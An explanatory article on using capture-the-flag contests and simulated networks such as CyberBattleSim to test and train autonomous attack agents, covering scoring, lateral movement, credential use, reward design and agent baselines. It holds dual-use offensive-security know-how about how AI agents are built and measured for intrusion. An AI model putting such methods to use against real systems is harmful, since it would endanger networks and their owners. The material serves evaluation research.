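# Capture-the-Flag Exercises as Templates for Testing Autonomous Agents in Security

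## What a capture-the-flag exercise is and what it offers a test of agents

A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) is a computer-security contest or drill in which players break into or defend prepared systems and prove success by recovering a secret. The secret, called the flag, is usually a short string of text that the organisers place where a player can read it only after solving the problem. The name comes from the outdoor game. People have played CTFs since the 1990s, for sport and for training. Researchers now give the same problems to agents, which are programs that choose their own actions towards a goal, to measure how well they can attack or defend computers.

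### The main forms

Most contests follow the Jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency that draws on data from 879 public contests, describes the format as a set of stand-alone problems that a team may attempt in broadly any order. Each problem comes as files to download, a server to connect to, or both. A cryptography problem may provide an encrypted message, and a forensics problem may provide a damaged file. A "pwn" problem (slang for owning a machine) provides a running service with a flaw that lets the player take it over. Teams work in parallel and cannot disrupt each other's servers. Organisers either fix the points in advance or set them based on players' results. *What is a CTF?*, a help page from the security contest host Hack The Box, gives the example of a challenge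 that starts with 300 base points and 700 bonus points and loses value as more players solve it.

In an attack-defence contest, each team typically runs a copy of the same machine with the same flawed services. It has to find the flaws, fix them on its own copy and exploit them on the other teams' copies. Trickel, Disperati and colleagues describe a platform that automates such contests in *Shell We Play A Game?*. In each round, a program writes new flags to every team's machine and tests whether the services still work. A team could protect its flags by switching off a flawed service, but the rules of such contests usually withhold points for a service that is down.

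In a third form, the player breaks into a network machine by machine. Janse van Rensburg and Baker count contests built on vulnerable virtual machines (software copies of whole computers) as a variant of Jeopardy, because nobody has to defend anything. *Hit 'em Where it Hurts* (Doupé, Egele and colleagues, 2011) describes an early example, the 2008 edition of iCTF, an international contest for universities. It was a "treasure hunt" in which teams had to break into one host after another in a set order. This form comes closest to an intrusion into a company, and Microsoft drew on such a challenge for one of the scenarios in CyberBattleSim, its simulated network of 2021. The boundaries between forms are loose, and *CTF for education* (2026) divides contests differently, into attack-based, defence-based, Jeopardy and gamified types.

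Live contests began in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, whose organisers switched to attack-defence in 2002. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, staged the first contest without human players, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which it modelled on the human tournaments, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Seven machines searched for flaws in software that DARPA (2016) said nobody had analysed before. They attacked their opponents through those flaws and wrote patches to protect themselves. The scoring used availability as a multiplier, Communications of the ACM reported, and a system named Mayhem won after 96 rounds with 270,042 points. Mayhem then entered DEF CON's human contest and came last of 15. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that a team using its language-model system won a small contest at Florida State University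 in November 2025, beating an otherwise human field of students by 215 points to 205. The paper takes this single event as evidence that the approach is feasible and does not claim general superiority over human experts.

### One challenge, from description to flag

A challenge from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, is a small example of the whole procedure. CTFtime's *Crypto Warmup 2*, a player's account of the solution, lists it as an easy cryptography problem worth 75 points. The description includes a question about whether the player has heard of rot13 and one line of text: `cvpbPGS{guvf_vf_pelcgb!}`.

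Rot13 replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet. Since the alphabet has 26 letters, a second shift of 13 restores the original. The player turns c into p, v into i, p into c and b into o, leaves the punctuation unchanged, and gets `picoCTF{this_is_crypto!}`. The player submits that string, the scoring system compares it with the stored answer, and the team gains 75 points.

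The player knows the answer is right before submitting it, because it has the standard wrapper, the contest's name followed by braces. Janse van Rensburg and Baker give this as the reason for standard formats, which also remove the need for judging. They add that a flag written as a readable phrase invites guessing, especially once a player has recovered half of it, and that a random string does not. A flag proves only that somebody obtained the string, so the organiser has to make sure that solving the problem is the only practical way to obtain it.

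The exercise changes little when an agent takes the player's place. In the tests that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes, the agent could run shell commands and Python programs and submit answers through a separate tool. A program checked each answer against the reference flag, ignoring case, and allowed three submissions per challenge, which leaves little room for guessing. Each challenge was run three times, and the score was the average.

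### What an evaluator gains

The format gives an evaluator a bounded system. Each scenario, or complete test setting, fixes the machines, their weaknesses, and the agent's starting point, available actions and goal. The boundary also protects outsiders. Trickel and colleagues' platform keeps all traffic inside a private section of a commercial cloud, so attacks in the game cannot reach other computers. Janse van Rensburg and Baker add that even with such isolation, players must take care to attack only targets within the scope, the set of systems and actions that the test permits.

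Inside the boundary is a planted vulnerability, a weakness that the designer put there on purpose. An agent's failure is therefore informative, because the agent has missed something that exists. In a real company's network, it may find nothing because there is nothing to find. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 challenges from professional-level contests, includes a working solution script for every task so that a computer can confirm that the task is solvable. A challenge can also contain flaws that its designer doesn't know about. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the machines found flaws that the designers had not planted.

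CTFs also allow automatic scoring, because a program can check each submitted flag. Doupé and colleagues contrast them with the Cyber Defense Exercise, in which American military schools protected their networks while human evaluators watched and scored them. They call that method subjective, and impractical for a large contest because every team needs its own judge. A flag checker costs almost nothing and can run thousands of times. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, warn that an attacker who can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded can also keep trying, and can use the successes to improve the agent.

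Contests also leave a record of how people performed on the same problems. Zhang and colleagues rate difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original contest, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes in their set. Other researchers compare agents directly with a contest's human teams. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) ran 12 combinations of model and agent design on new challenges from a live event. The best one scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the top ten human teams, and cost $96.32 in fees to the model's provider. It also found that challenges hard for people were not necessarily hard for agents, and vice versa, so human solve time is a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for an agent.

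How well agents perform relative to humans in a capture-the-flag exercise depends heavily on which humans they are compared with. At NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on Hack The Box's platform in November 2025, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted challenges from the same set of 36, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026). The teams with agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams across the field, but at only 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best team with agents solved 32. Only 46 per cent of the human-only teams finished any challenge, so the average entrant is a weak standard for comparison. Humans also supervised the agents,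 so the results measure mixed teams more than agents working alone.

### What the format leaves out

Having a known weakness in the target makes a test informative but also unrealistic. *PACEbench* (2025) describes the usual benchmarks as working under a "presumption of guilt", meaning that the agent can assume its target is vulnerable. A real intruder first has to find out whether there is any way in, and may spend days on machines that have none.

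Most challenges also have no security team and no employees who might open an attachment, reuse a password or call the help desk about an odd screen. Doupé and colleagues observe that attackers can defeat sophisticated security mechanisms by luring an unsuspecting user, but a stand-alone puzzle doesn't test this because it has no users. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that even its hardest single challenges test skills in isolation, and that its larger practice networks lack active defenders and defensive tooling. The model under test was also not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. For these reasons, the institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

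In practice, an attacker who is noticed loses the chance to try again. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments where an attacker can easily reset and try again, such as a program file on the attacker's own computer, from environments where failed attempts may prevent further ones, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. A CTF puzzle that restarts from the same state after every failure is the first kind, even when it involves a login page.

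Designers can add some risk of detection to an exercise. In the 2010 iCTF, any team whose traffic triggered an intrusion alert lost its connection for ten minutes, unless it spent game money to bribe the fictional administrators. But the teams knew exactly how the alarm was configured, which real intruders rarely do. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) places a language-model defender inside the network. The attacking agents were less stealthy than instructed, and the paper warns that it probably overestimates how well such a defender would detect an intruder.

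### Agents inside a network

Descriptions of network attacks use a few common terms. A node is one machine, service or resource in the scenario. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens used to sign in. The attacker tries to gain control of nodes, and the defender tries to detect the attacker and remove it. An owned node is one that the attacker controls and can act from. Lateral movement means moving from one owned node to others in the same network. In Microsoft's illustration, the attacker starts on an ordinary office computer, signs in to another with a stored credential, takes over a web server and finds the connection details for a database there. The attacker starts without a map of the network and sees only what its own actions have revealed, which is called partial observability.

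Reinforcement learning is one way to produce an agent for such a setting. The agent receives an observation, for example the nodes it has discovered so far, and chooses an action. The environment carries the action out and returns a new observation together with a number, the reward. This repeats until the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a limit on steps, and one such run is an episode. Over an episode of n steps the agent tries to make the total

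R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

as large as possible, where each r is the reward for one step. At first it acts more or less at random. After many episodes the training procedure has made the actions that led to high totals more likely. Wei and colleagues write the usual reward for a CTF in its barest form: 1 if the agent has solved the task and 0 otherwise. An agent that never stumbles on the flag then has nothing to learn from, which is a reason for designers to pay out smaller rewards along the way.

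Such an agent learns behaviour specific to its training environment. It chooses from a fixed set of actions and has seen only that network or similar ones. Microsoft points out that an agent that observes only part of its environment can still memorise one successful sequence of moves, which is useless elsewhere.

An agent built on a language model arrives with general knowledge from its training on text. It can read a challenge description that it has never met and write a command in reply. The model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Zhang and colleagues set the loop out in three operations:

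- Act: from the contents of its memory, the model writes a response that includes a command.
- Execute: the scaffold runs the command in the environment and collects the output.
- Update: the scaffold adds the response and the output to the memory, and the loop begins again.

The agent's memory held the original instructions and the last three exchanges. This loop does not change the model itself, so anything the agent learns during an attempt is lost with the memory.

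A test result therefore describes a model and its scaffold together. When Zhang and colleagues gave two leading models of 2024 a fuller terminal and web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved and GPT-4o got worse. Wei and colleagues started from a fixed open model and let it rewrite its own prompts and working procedure, retry failed tasks and train on its own successful attempts. Eight hours of computing on a single high-end processor raised its success on a set of school-level challenges by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline. Training on successes also shows that the two kinds of agent overlap, since a language model can learn from a flag checker too.

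An agent's scenario can be simulated or emulated. In a simulation, actions change variables and do not attack real software. CyberBattleSim, for example, executes no machine code. When its attacker "exploits" a vulnerability, the program checks whether certain conditions hold, applies a set probability of success and records the outcome. An emulation runs real operating systems and software, usually on virtual machines. A cyber range is an emulated network of several machines built for exercises or tests. Commands in an emulation must be correct in every detail because real programs either accept or reject them.

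Simulation suits reinforcement learning, which needs many episodes that each take little compute. Microsoft also considers the abstraction a safeguard, because nobody can use an agent trained this way directly against a real network. However, an agent that selects "attack the file server" from a menu shows only that it can choose a good moment for the attack, so the simulation doesn't test whether it could carry the attack out.

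## How an exercise becomes a network described by parameters

Microsoft's *CyberBattleSim* is a Python program that simulates an attack on a company's network. The research project began in February 2020, and Microsoft released the code in April 2021. The program uses the interface of OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that lets researchers run the same learning algorithm on a video game or a simulated network. CyberBattleSim covers only the stage after a break-in, when the attacker already controls one node and tries to take over others by lateral movement.

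Microsoft's announcement includes a code example inspired by a CTF challenge, in which the attacker's goal is to own valuable nodes and resources. A human player reads web pages, notices clues and types commands. In the simulation, which has no web pages and accepts no real commands, the designer describes the network in a structured file, and the program uses that file to determine what each of the attacker's moves achieves.

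### What the designer writes down

Microsoft's code for another of its sample networks shows what such a file contains. Each node has a name and an entry with these fields:

- Properties are labels for what the node runs, such as `Ubuntu`, `MySql` or `Win10Patched`.
- The node value is a number for how much owning the node is worth. The starting machine has a value of 0, an ordinary machine 100, and the last machine, which holds the flag, 1,000.
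- Services are the protocols on which the node accepts connections. Each service can have a list of the credentials that open it.
- Firewall rules state which protocols may enter and leave the node.
- Vulnerabilities are the weaknesses planted on the node. Each has a description, a type, an outcome, a cost and a message for the person running the simulation.
- Two switches record whether the attacker owns the node from the start and whether the defender may wipe and reinstall it.

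The sample represents stored credentials as outcomes of vulnerabilities and has no separate field for them. If a Linux machine holds the password of a Windows machine, the designer gives the Linux machine a vulnerability that reveals the password, along with the name of the Windows machine and the port to use, which in CyberBattleSim is just the name of a protocol. The designer then adds the same password to the list that the Windows machine accepts. The password is an ordinary string, such as `WindowsPassword!2`, and only the matching strings link the two machines.

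The messages have no effect on the simulation and can be misleading. When the attacker takes an ordinary Linux machine in the sample, the message describes it as having no intrinsic value, although its value field, which counts toward what the agent earns, is 100.

The designer also lists every name the scenario may use. The sample lists 14 properties, 8 ports, 5 local vulnerabilities and 2 remote ones. These lists determine how many choices the agent has, including choices that make no sense on a particular machine.

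### A vulnerability without an exploit

Because the program runs no exploit, it checks conditions and applies a set probability instead. Microsoft expresses the conditions as a precondition, which is a Boolean formula (one that is either true or false) about the node's properties. For a vulnerability with precondition φ and success probability p, the chance of a successful attack on node n is

Pr(success) = p if φ is true of n's properties, and 0 otherwise.

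To make a weakness affect only unpatched Windows 10 machines, a designer could set its precondition to `Win10 AND NOT Win10Patched`. The Windows machines in the sample network have both labels, so the formula is false for them and the attack would always fail. If the designer deleted the second label, they would all become vulnerable, and an attack with p = 0.25 would need four attempts on average (1/p). Microsoft presents this kind of change as a use of the simulation, since it can show how much an organisation gains by keeping its systems up to date.

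A designer can define a vulnerability in one node's entry or once for the whole network in a shared library. For a vulnerability in the library, the precondition selects the nodes on which it is active. The sample network defines vulnerabilities only in node entries, and its library is empty.

A successful attack produces one of several predefined outcomes. It can reveal a credential, another node or the properties of a node, or it can give the attacker ownership of a node or higher privileges on it. Microsoft's examples include a remote weakness in which a GitHub project (a shared collection of code) has credentials in its change history, and a local one in which credentials can be extracted from a system's cache.

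The designer can also plant attacks that always fail. On the sample's Linux machines, an attempt to gain administrator rights has a cost of 100 and no benefit, and a search for files that exist only on Windows has a cost of 10. Microsoft's code marks these attacks as traps. They penalise an agent that tries every attack on every machine and give it a reason to use the property labels.

This model leaves out the content of a clue. Finding a password in an old version of a program and finding one in a forgotten text file are different problems for a human player, who has to think of looking in each place and recognise the password there. In the simulation, they can differ only in their names, costs and probabilities. An agent can learn that the attack called `ScanBashHistory` is useful on machines labelled `Ubuntu` without any information about what a command history is.

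### Three kinds of action

From a node it owns, the attacker can launch a local or remote attack or connect to another node. A local attack exploits a weakness on the owned node, and a remote attack exploits one on another node that the attacker has discovered. A connection uses a credential to take control of another node.

Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, give three conditions for a successful connection. The attacker must have discovered the target, choose the port of a service running there, and supply a credential that matches the target. Firewall rules can also prevent a connection. When Microsoft ran an agent that chose actions at random, the logs recorded failures from both blocked traffic and incorrect credentials.

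Each action needs further details, which is why the number of possible actions grows quickly. A local attack needs a node and a vulnerability. A remote attack needs a source, a target and a vulnerability, and a connection needs a source, a target, a port and a credential. With N nodes, L local vulnerabilities, M remote vulnerabilities, P ports and K credentials, the number of combinations is

N × L + N² × M + N² × P × K.

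With the sample file's lists of ports and vulnerabilities, a network of ten nodes and ten credentials has 50 local attacks, 200 remote attacks and 8,000 connections, for a total of 8,250 actions. Doubling both the nodes and the credentials raises the total to 64,900, almost eight times as many.

Most of these actions are useless at any given moment. At the start of an episode, the attacker has no credentials, so none of the 8,000 connections can succeed. If each credential opens one port on one node, an attacker with all ten credentials can make at most 100 successful connections, one per credential from each of the ten possible sources. Microsoft names the large number of actions as a particular difficulty for reinforcement learning in security, since video games usually offer only a handful of moves.

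Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, report another problem with the original program. An invalid action made it crash, so an agent had to know which actions were valid before choosing one, which many standard learning algorithms cannot do. Kunz and colleagues added a software layer that intercepts invalid actions and can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. This let them use algorithms from an ordinary library.

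### What the agent sees

Kunz and colleagues describe two groups of information that the agent receives after each action. One covers the last step, such as how many nodes it revealed, which credentials it produced and whether any attempted lateral movement succeeded. The other covers the whole episode so far and includes the number of discovered nodes, their known properties and all the credentials collected.

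The known properties form a table with one row for each node and one column for each property. A 1 means the node has the property, a 0 means it does not, and a question mark means the agent does not yet know. In an example in Microsoft's code, the agent begins with a complete row for its own Linux machine and question marks everywhere else. When it discovers the second node, that node's row changes to show a Windows machine with a database, and the rows below remain unknown.

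Many reinforcement-learning agents have no memory of their own, so without the record of the whole episode they would lose track of a password one step after finding it. Even so, Microsoft describes storing and retrieving credentials as an unsolved problem in training.

Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, model an attack in CyberBattleSim as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is the standard mathematical description of repeated decisions under partial observability. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so earlier history adds nothing. The usual definition is a list of seven items, (S, A, T, r, Ω, O, γ), and each has a counterpart in the network:

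| Symbol | Meaning | Counterpart in CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | Which nodes the attacker owns, what it has discovered, and the condition of every service, firewall rule and machine |
| A | The possible actions | Local attacks, remote attacks and connections, with their details |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a changes state s into state s′ | Preconditions, success probabilities, checks on credentials and firewalls, and the defender's moves |
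| r(s, a, s′) | The reward for that step | Node values and smaller payments, minus costs |
| Ω | The possible observations | Every set of reports that the agent could receive |
| O(s′, a, o) | The probability of observation o after action a leads to state s′ | The program's rules for what it reports |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards | A setting of the training procedure |

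An episode begins with the attacker owning only the starting node. At step t, the agent has received observations o₁ to oₜ and must choose an action using only these.

Each defensive action also changes the state fields that determine whether the attacker's next move works. The built-in defender in Microsoft's *CyberBattleSim* does not learn. In an example in the program's guide, it scans two nodes every five steps and detects an infected one with a probability of 0.6. When it detects one, it reinstalls the machine, which takes several steps and removes the attacker. Kunz and colleagues found that the program already contained other defensive actions that this defender did not use, such as blocking a type of traffic or stopping a service. They made these available to a defender that learns.

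*Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) defines a simulated network as a finite state machine, a system that is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. If each of ten nodes can be undiscovered, discovered or owned, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of node states even without counting credentials, although the rules make many of them impossible.

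### The toy network, from clues to edges

The decision process describes how an attack unfolds, while a graph describes the network in which it takes place. d'Andréa, François and colleagues, in *Vulnet*, define a scenario as a graph

e = (H, V),

where H is the set of hosts, their word for nodes, and V is the set of possible exploits. Each host has two attributes. Its "interest" is its value to the attacker, and its "breach" is true only if the attacker starts there. Each exploit is an edge, or arrow, with five attributes:

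v = ⟨source, target, cost, type, outcome⟩.

The type is local or remote. The outcome can be discovery of the target, discovery of the target and a credential for it, control by the attacker, or a minor exploit with no takeover. A separate set C contains all the credentials. In this notation, the Linux machine in Microsoft's sample that holds a Windows password has the edge ⟨Linux machine, Windows machine, 1, local, leaked credential⟩. The definition is simpler than CyberBattleSim itself because it omits properties, preconditions, firewall rules and probabilities of success.

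Microsoft's toy CTF network has ten nodes. Walter and colleagues used the solved example in the code to infer a successful route from the client, the computer where the attacker starts:

1. `Website`
2. `GitHubProject`
3. `AzureStorage`, a store of files in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure
4. `Website.Directory`, a folder on the website
5. `Sharepoint`, a site where employees share documents
6. `AzureResourceManager`, the service that controls what a customer runs on Azure
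7. `Website[user=monitor]`, the website under a user account called monitor
8. `AzureResourceManager[user=monitor]`
9. `AzureVM`, a virtual machine on Azure

The website shows how the designer converts clues into edges. According to Kunz and colleagues, the site accepts connections from any node and has three weaknesses. One exposes other hosts, another reveals a folder that contains a text file, and the third provides credentials from that file. A human player would have to find the folder, open the file and recognise a password in it. In the graph, finding the folder becomes an edge that reveals a node, and reading the file becomes one that reveals a credential.

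The other clues follow the same pattern. Microsoft's example weaknesses include a SharePoint site with a file containing an access token for a storage account. A player would have to recognise the token and work out where to use it, but the simulated attacker receives it as a credential with its destination attached. Microsoft says the best strategy for taking over the whole network needs only about 20 actions, or roughly two for each node after the client.

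Several nodes in the toy network are not machines. The folder and the GitHub project are nodes because a player can find something there, and the monitor account appears as two nodes because it has different rights from the account the attacker used before. The network therefore represents gaining higher privileges in the same way as moving to another computer. Judging by their names, the ten nodes represent seven separate systems. An agent that owns the website and its monitor account owns two nodes but only one system, so counting owned nodes can overstate how far the agent has spread.

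The numbered route is also only one order in which to solve the puzzle. The attacker can act from any node it owns, including one it took much earlier. d'Andréa and colleagues give a two-step path from the website to its monitor account, in which the attacker discovers the GitHub project and then obtains the account's credentials through a weakness elsewhere in the network. This path suggests that the attacker can at least skip several nodes on the way to the monitor account, although Walter and colleagues write that it has to own the full network to reach the end of the route.

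Because the network is a list of entries, researchers can change its contents without building any machines. Walter and colleagues added traps to the toy network by copying existing nodes. Some of the copies were decoys, which look like real machines but accept no credential. Others were honeypots, which the attacker can take over but which contain only false credentials and links to dummy machines. Both kinds of trap hindered the trained attackers more when the traps were near the start of the route. The original simulation has no deception, so the agent's information about a node there is incomplete but reliable.

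### What the abstraction leaves out

CyberBattleSim does not simulate network traffic. Microsoft calls this a significant limitation, but explains that its developers did not consider traffic necessary for the project's aim, which was to understand how a network's layout and configuration affect lateral movement. In a real company, employees sign in and open files all day, and a defender has to distinguish an attacker from them. CyberBattleSim's built-in defender detects infected machines at random. With the settings in Microsoft's example and ten nodes to choose from, it has a roughly 12 per cent chance of catching a given infected machine at each scan, however cautious the attacker has been, so an agent trained against it has no reason to learn stealth.

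The simulation also simplifies time. Each attack takes one step, whether the real equivalent would need a second or a day. The designer can reduce the agent's reward for a slow or difficult attack, but this does not give the defender more time to respond. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) compares CyberBattleSim with several other simulators and concludes that none of them combines realistic sign-in delays, real exploit chains and traffic that follows human behaviour.

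In return, the simulation is quick and easy to run. *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (2025) cites as an advantage that researchers can use it without a full network infrastructure. d'Andréa and colleagues needed about four hours on average to train an agent from scratch 50 times on one network. Kunz and colleagues report that a single training run on CyGIL, an environment that uses real software, took several days even for a fairly small network. The hardware and tasks differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of the difference in speed.

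The lack of real code, which Microsoft sees as a safeguard, protects only until someone connects the agent's menu of actions to real tools. The developers of CybORG, another training environment, deliberately made that connection. Kunz and colleagues describe a test in which agents trained in CybORG's simulation then attacked a small network of three virtual machines with professional security tools. About two-thirds of the transfers worked. The same transfer would be harder from CyberBattleSim, because its designers, unlike CybORG's, did not build the simulation to match the real tools.

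The simulation also covers only part of what attackers do. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, groups it into 14 tactics, or immediate aims. *MITRE ATT&CK Tactics Classification*, a documentation page for the later extension C-CyberBattleSim, lists five of them in the original program: reconnaissance, discovery, access to credentials, privilege escalation and lateral movement. The extension covers 11, including evading defences and exfiltration (copying data out of the network). The original has no action for exfiltration, so a designer representing the theft of a customer database has to give the database server a high value and treat taking control of it as the theft.

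## How owning valuable nodes is made into a goal, and what agents learn from it

A high value on a database server gives an agent a reason to take it, but the designer has to define separately when the attack has succeeded, using a condition that a program can check. In a stand-alone CTF puzzle, the agent succeeds by recovering the flag. In a network of many nodes, the designer can choose among several conditions, and an agent that meets one can fail another.

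### Ways to define winning

CyberBattleSim lets the designer set the goal as a number of nodes (`own_atleast`), a share of the network (`own_atleast_percent`) or a total reward. Microsoft's guide to the program includes two commands for testing an agent on a short chain of machines. One requires the agent to own 20 per cent of the network, while the other sets the ownership goal to zero and requires a total reward of 50.

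A longer example in the guide adds the built-in defender. The attacker wins if it owns all ten nodes or if the network's availability falls below 80 per cent. A machine is out of service while the defender reinstalls it, so a defender that reinstalls too many at once loses. If every machine counts equally, reinstalling three of the ten at once is enough, and the attacker can win without owning anything valuable.

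In other environments, the goal is to take particular machines. Goel and colleagues describe the Network Attack Simulator (NASim) as a lightweight environment for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Its designer marks certain hosts as sensitive. The agent succeeds when it has taken all of them, and the other machines are useful only as a route to them.

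In CybORG, the training environment whose agents also attacked real virtual machines, the attacker's goal can be to disrupt a single server. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) describes a network with five user machines, three company servers and a protected group of four operational machines. One of the four, the operational server, runs a service that a factory depends on. Firewalls block direct access to it from the user machines, so the attacker has to go through the company servers. It then tries to disrupt the operational server for as long as possible. The defender loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts that server, but only 0.1 to 1 point when the attacker gains administrator rights on another machine.

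The goal can also concern data. Stratosphere IPS's *Getting Started*, a guide to the training environment NetSecGame, includes a task file in which the attacker must copy data from a file server to a remote server that it controls. The file has fields for the networks, hosts and services the attacker should know about, the hosts it should control and the data it should hold, but only the data field is filled in. The attacker could therefore own every machine and still lose. It starts with the remote server and one random machine inside the network, and has 25 steps. The defender's goal is to block all attackers.

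C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* sets out three goals for one and the same network:

- Under "control", the episode ends when the agent has full administrator rights on every controllable node that it can reach from its starting point.
- Under "disruption", it ends when the agent has disabled every reachable node that can be stopped.
- Under "discovery", it ends when the agent has found every reachable node, collected the data and copied it out.

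Counting only reachable and controllable nodes keeps a percentage goal from being set impossibly high. Goel and colleagues tested agents on a network of 22 nodes, of which only 12 were exploitable; the others were components such as firewalls. An agent that takes all 12 owns 55 per cent of the network, so no agent could meet a goal of owning 60 per cent of all nodes.

### How the total reward adds up

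The goal decides whether an episode counts as a success, and the reward is what the agent learns from. Goel and colleagues write the attacker's total in its simplest form as the sum of the values of the nodes it has compromised. In their example, a workstation is worth 10 and a domain controller, the server that manages sign-ins for a whole company, is worth 100. A fuller version subtracts the cost of each action and adds a bonus for winning:

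R = Σ value(v) − Σ cost(aₜ) + B × w

The first sum runs over the nodes the agent took during the episode, counting each node once. The second runs over all its actions, a₁ to aₙ. B is the winning bonus, and w is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise.

C-CyberBattleSim uses a more general form, in which the reward for each action is a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties. The bonuses include the value of an owned node and rewards for collecting data, exfiltrating it, and winning the episode. The penalties include those for launching an attack, making an attempt that a firewall blocks, trying to take a node the agent already owns, and losing the episode.

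The designer sets the weights to reflect what they consider good play. In Stratosphere IPS's task file, success adds 100 points, each step subtracts 1 and failure subtracts 10. If the program adds these up, an attacker that finishes in 10 steps scores 90, and one that runs out of time after 25 steps scores −35. Nodes have no value, so an attacker that gets close to the data without reaching it scores no higher than one that makes no progress.

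Walter and colleagues chose a very different balance when they added decoys and honeypots to the toy network:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker reaches the goal | +5,000 |
| Attacker takes control of a node | +1,000 |
| Attack works | +50 |
| Each use of an attack | −1 |
| Repeated mistake | −1 |
| Wrong password | −10 |
| First contact with a decoy or honeypot | −100 |

Taking all nine nodes beyond the starting machine earns 9,000 points, and the bonus raises the total to 14,000, ignoring smaller rewards. An agent that takes seven nodes without an error and then gets stuck scores about 7,000. An agent that wins after almost 5,000 repeated mistakes loses about 5,000 points for them but still scores higher, at about 9,000. A designer who cares about stealth would want the first agent to score higher, and could achieve this by raising the penalty for each mistake from 1 point to 2.

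### Two agents on five nodes

A small invented network shows how much depends on the goal. It has five nodes. The agent starts on one of them, which has no value, and the other four are worth 10, 20, 20 and 100. Agent A takes the nodes worth 10, 20 and 20. Agent B takes the nodes worth 10 and 100. If actions cost nothing and there is no bonus, their rewards are

R(A) = 10 + 20 + 20 = 50
R(B) = 10 + 100 = 110

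With the starting node included, A owns four nodes out of five, or 80 per cent, and B owns three, or 60 per cent.

| Goal | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own at least 80 per cent of the network | Passes | Fails |
| Own at least 60 per cent of the network | Passes | Passes |
| Earn a total reward of at least 100 | Fails | Passes |
| Own the node worth 100 | Fails | Passes |
| Copy data from that node to an outside server | Fails | Fails unless it also copies the data |

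Agent A spreads more widely and agent B reaches the most valuable machine, so which is better depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A goal that A meets suits an evaluator asking how far an infection could spread, and a goal that B meets suits one asking whether the customer database is safe.

Details of the scoring can also change the result, even if both agents act exactly as before. If the designer leaves out the starting node, which both agents got for free, A owns three of the four remaining nodes, or 75 per cent, and fails the 80 per cent goal. A bonus of 100 for owning 80 per cent of all five nodes would raise A's reward to 150, ahead of B. B's lead also depends on one machine being worth 100. If it were worth 30, B would have earned 40, less than A.

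The penalty for each action matters less here. At 1 point per action, B could take 60 more actions than A before losing its lead, which allows a lot of aimless trying in a network this small.

### How an agent learns from the total

Several of Microsoft's baseline agents use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the reward still to come if it takes action a in situation s. After each step, it corrects the estimate with a rule that Goel and colleagues write as

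Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest estimate for any next action a′. The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects. Tabular Q-learning stores a separate estimate for every combination of situation and action. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to produce the estimates, which makes it practical for larger computer networks.

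A low γ, the weight on later rewards, can make a large bonus almost irrelevant to learning. Walter and colleagues ran their tabular agent with γ = 0.015, and the sample output in Microsoft's guide shows the same value for deep Q-learning. At this value, Walter and colleagues' winning bonus of 5,000 adds 75 to the estimate for an action one step before the winning move, about 1 two steps before, and about 0.02 three steps before. The last amount is less than the 1-point penalty for using an attack. Goel and colleagues used γ = 0.95, at which the same bonus would add 4,750, 4,513 and 4,287 at those steps.

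An agent with the lower setting pursues immediate rewards, which can work well in a network where most useful moves bring one. The winning bonus still counts toward the agent's score even though it had almost no influence on what the agent learned, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent planned its way to the goal.

### Baselines in the toy network

Microsoft compares agents by the number of steps they need to reach the goal and by their cumulative reward. The best route through the toy CTF network takes about 20 actions, and a first-time human player needs about 50 on average. An agent that chose actions at random took about 500 steps to reach the state shown in the announcement, though Microsoft does not describe that state as full ownership.

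By these numbers, a person's first attempt was about two and a half times as long as the best route, and the random run was at least 25 times as long as that route. The comparison with people is limited because a person can read the names of the nodes and the messages that appear after each action, while a learning agent gets lists of numbers and labels. The person also had no practice, and Microsoft notes that someone who plays the same network repeatedly can remember the right sequence and quickly find the best solution.

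Learning agents always practice over repeated episodes. In a benchmark on a simple network of variable size, Microsoft counted the actions that different algorithms needed to take full ownership in each episode. Q-learning gradually improved to human level, while some others still performed poorly after 50 episodes. The comparison with humans is between a person's early attempts and an agent's later ones.

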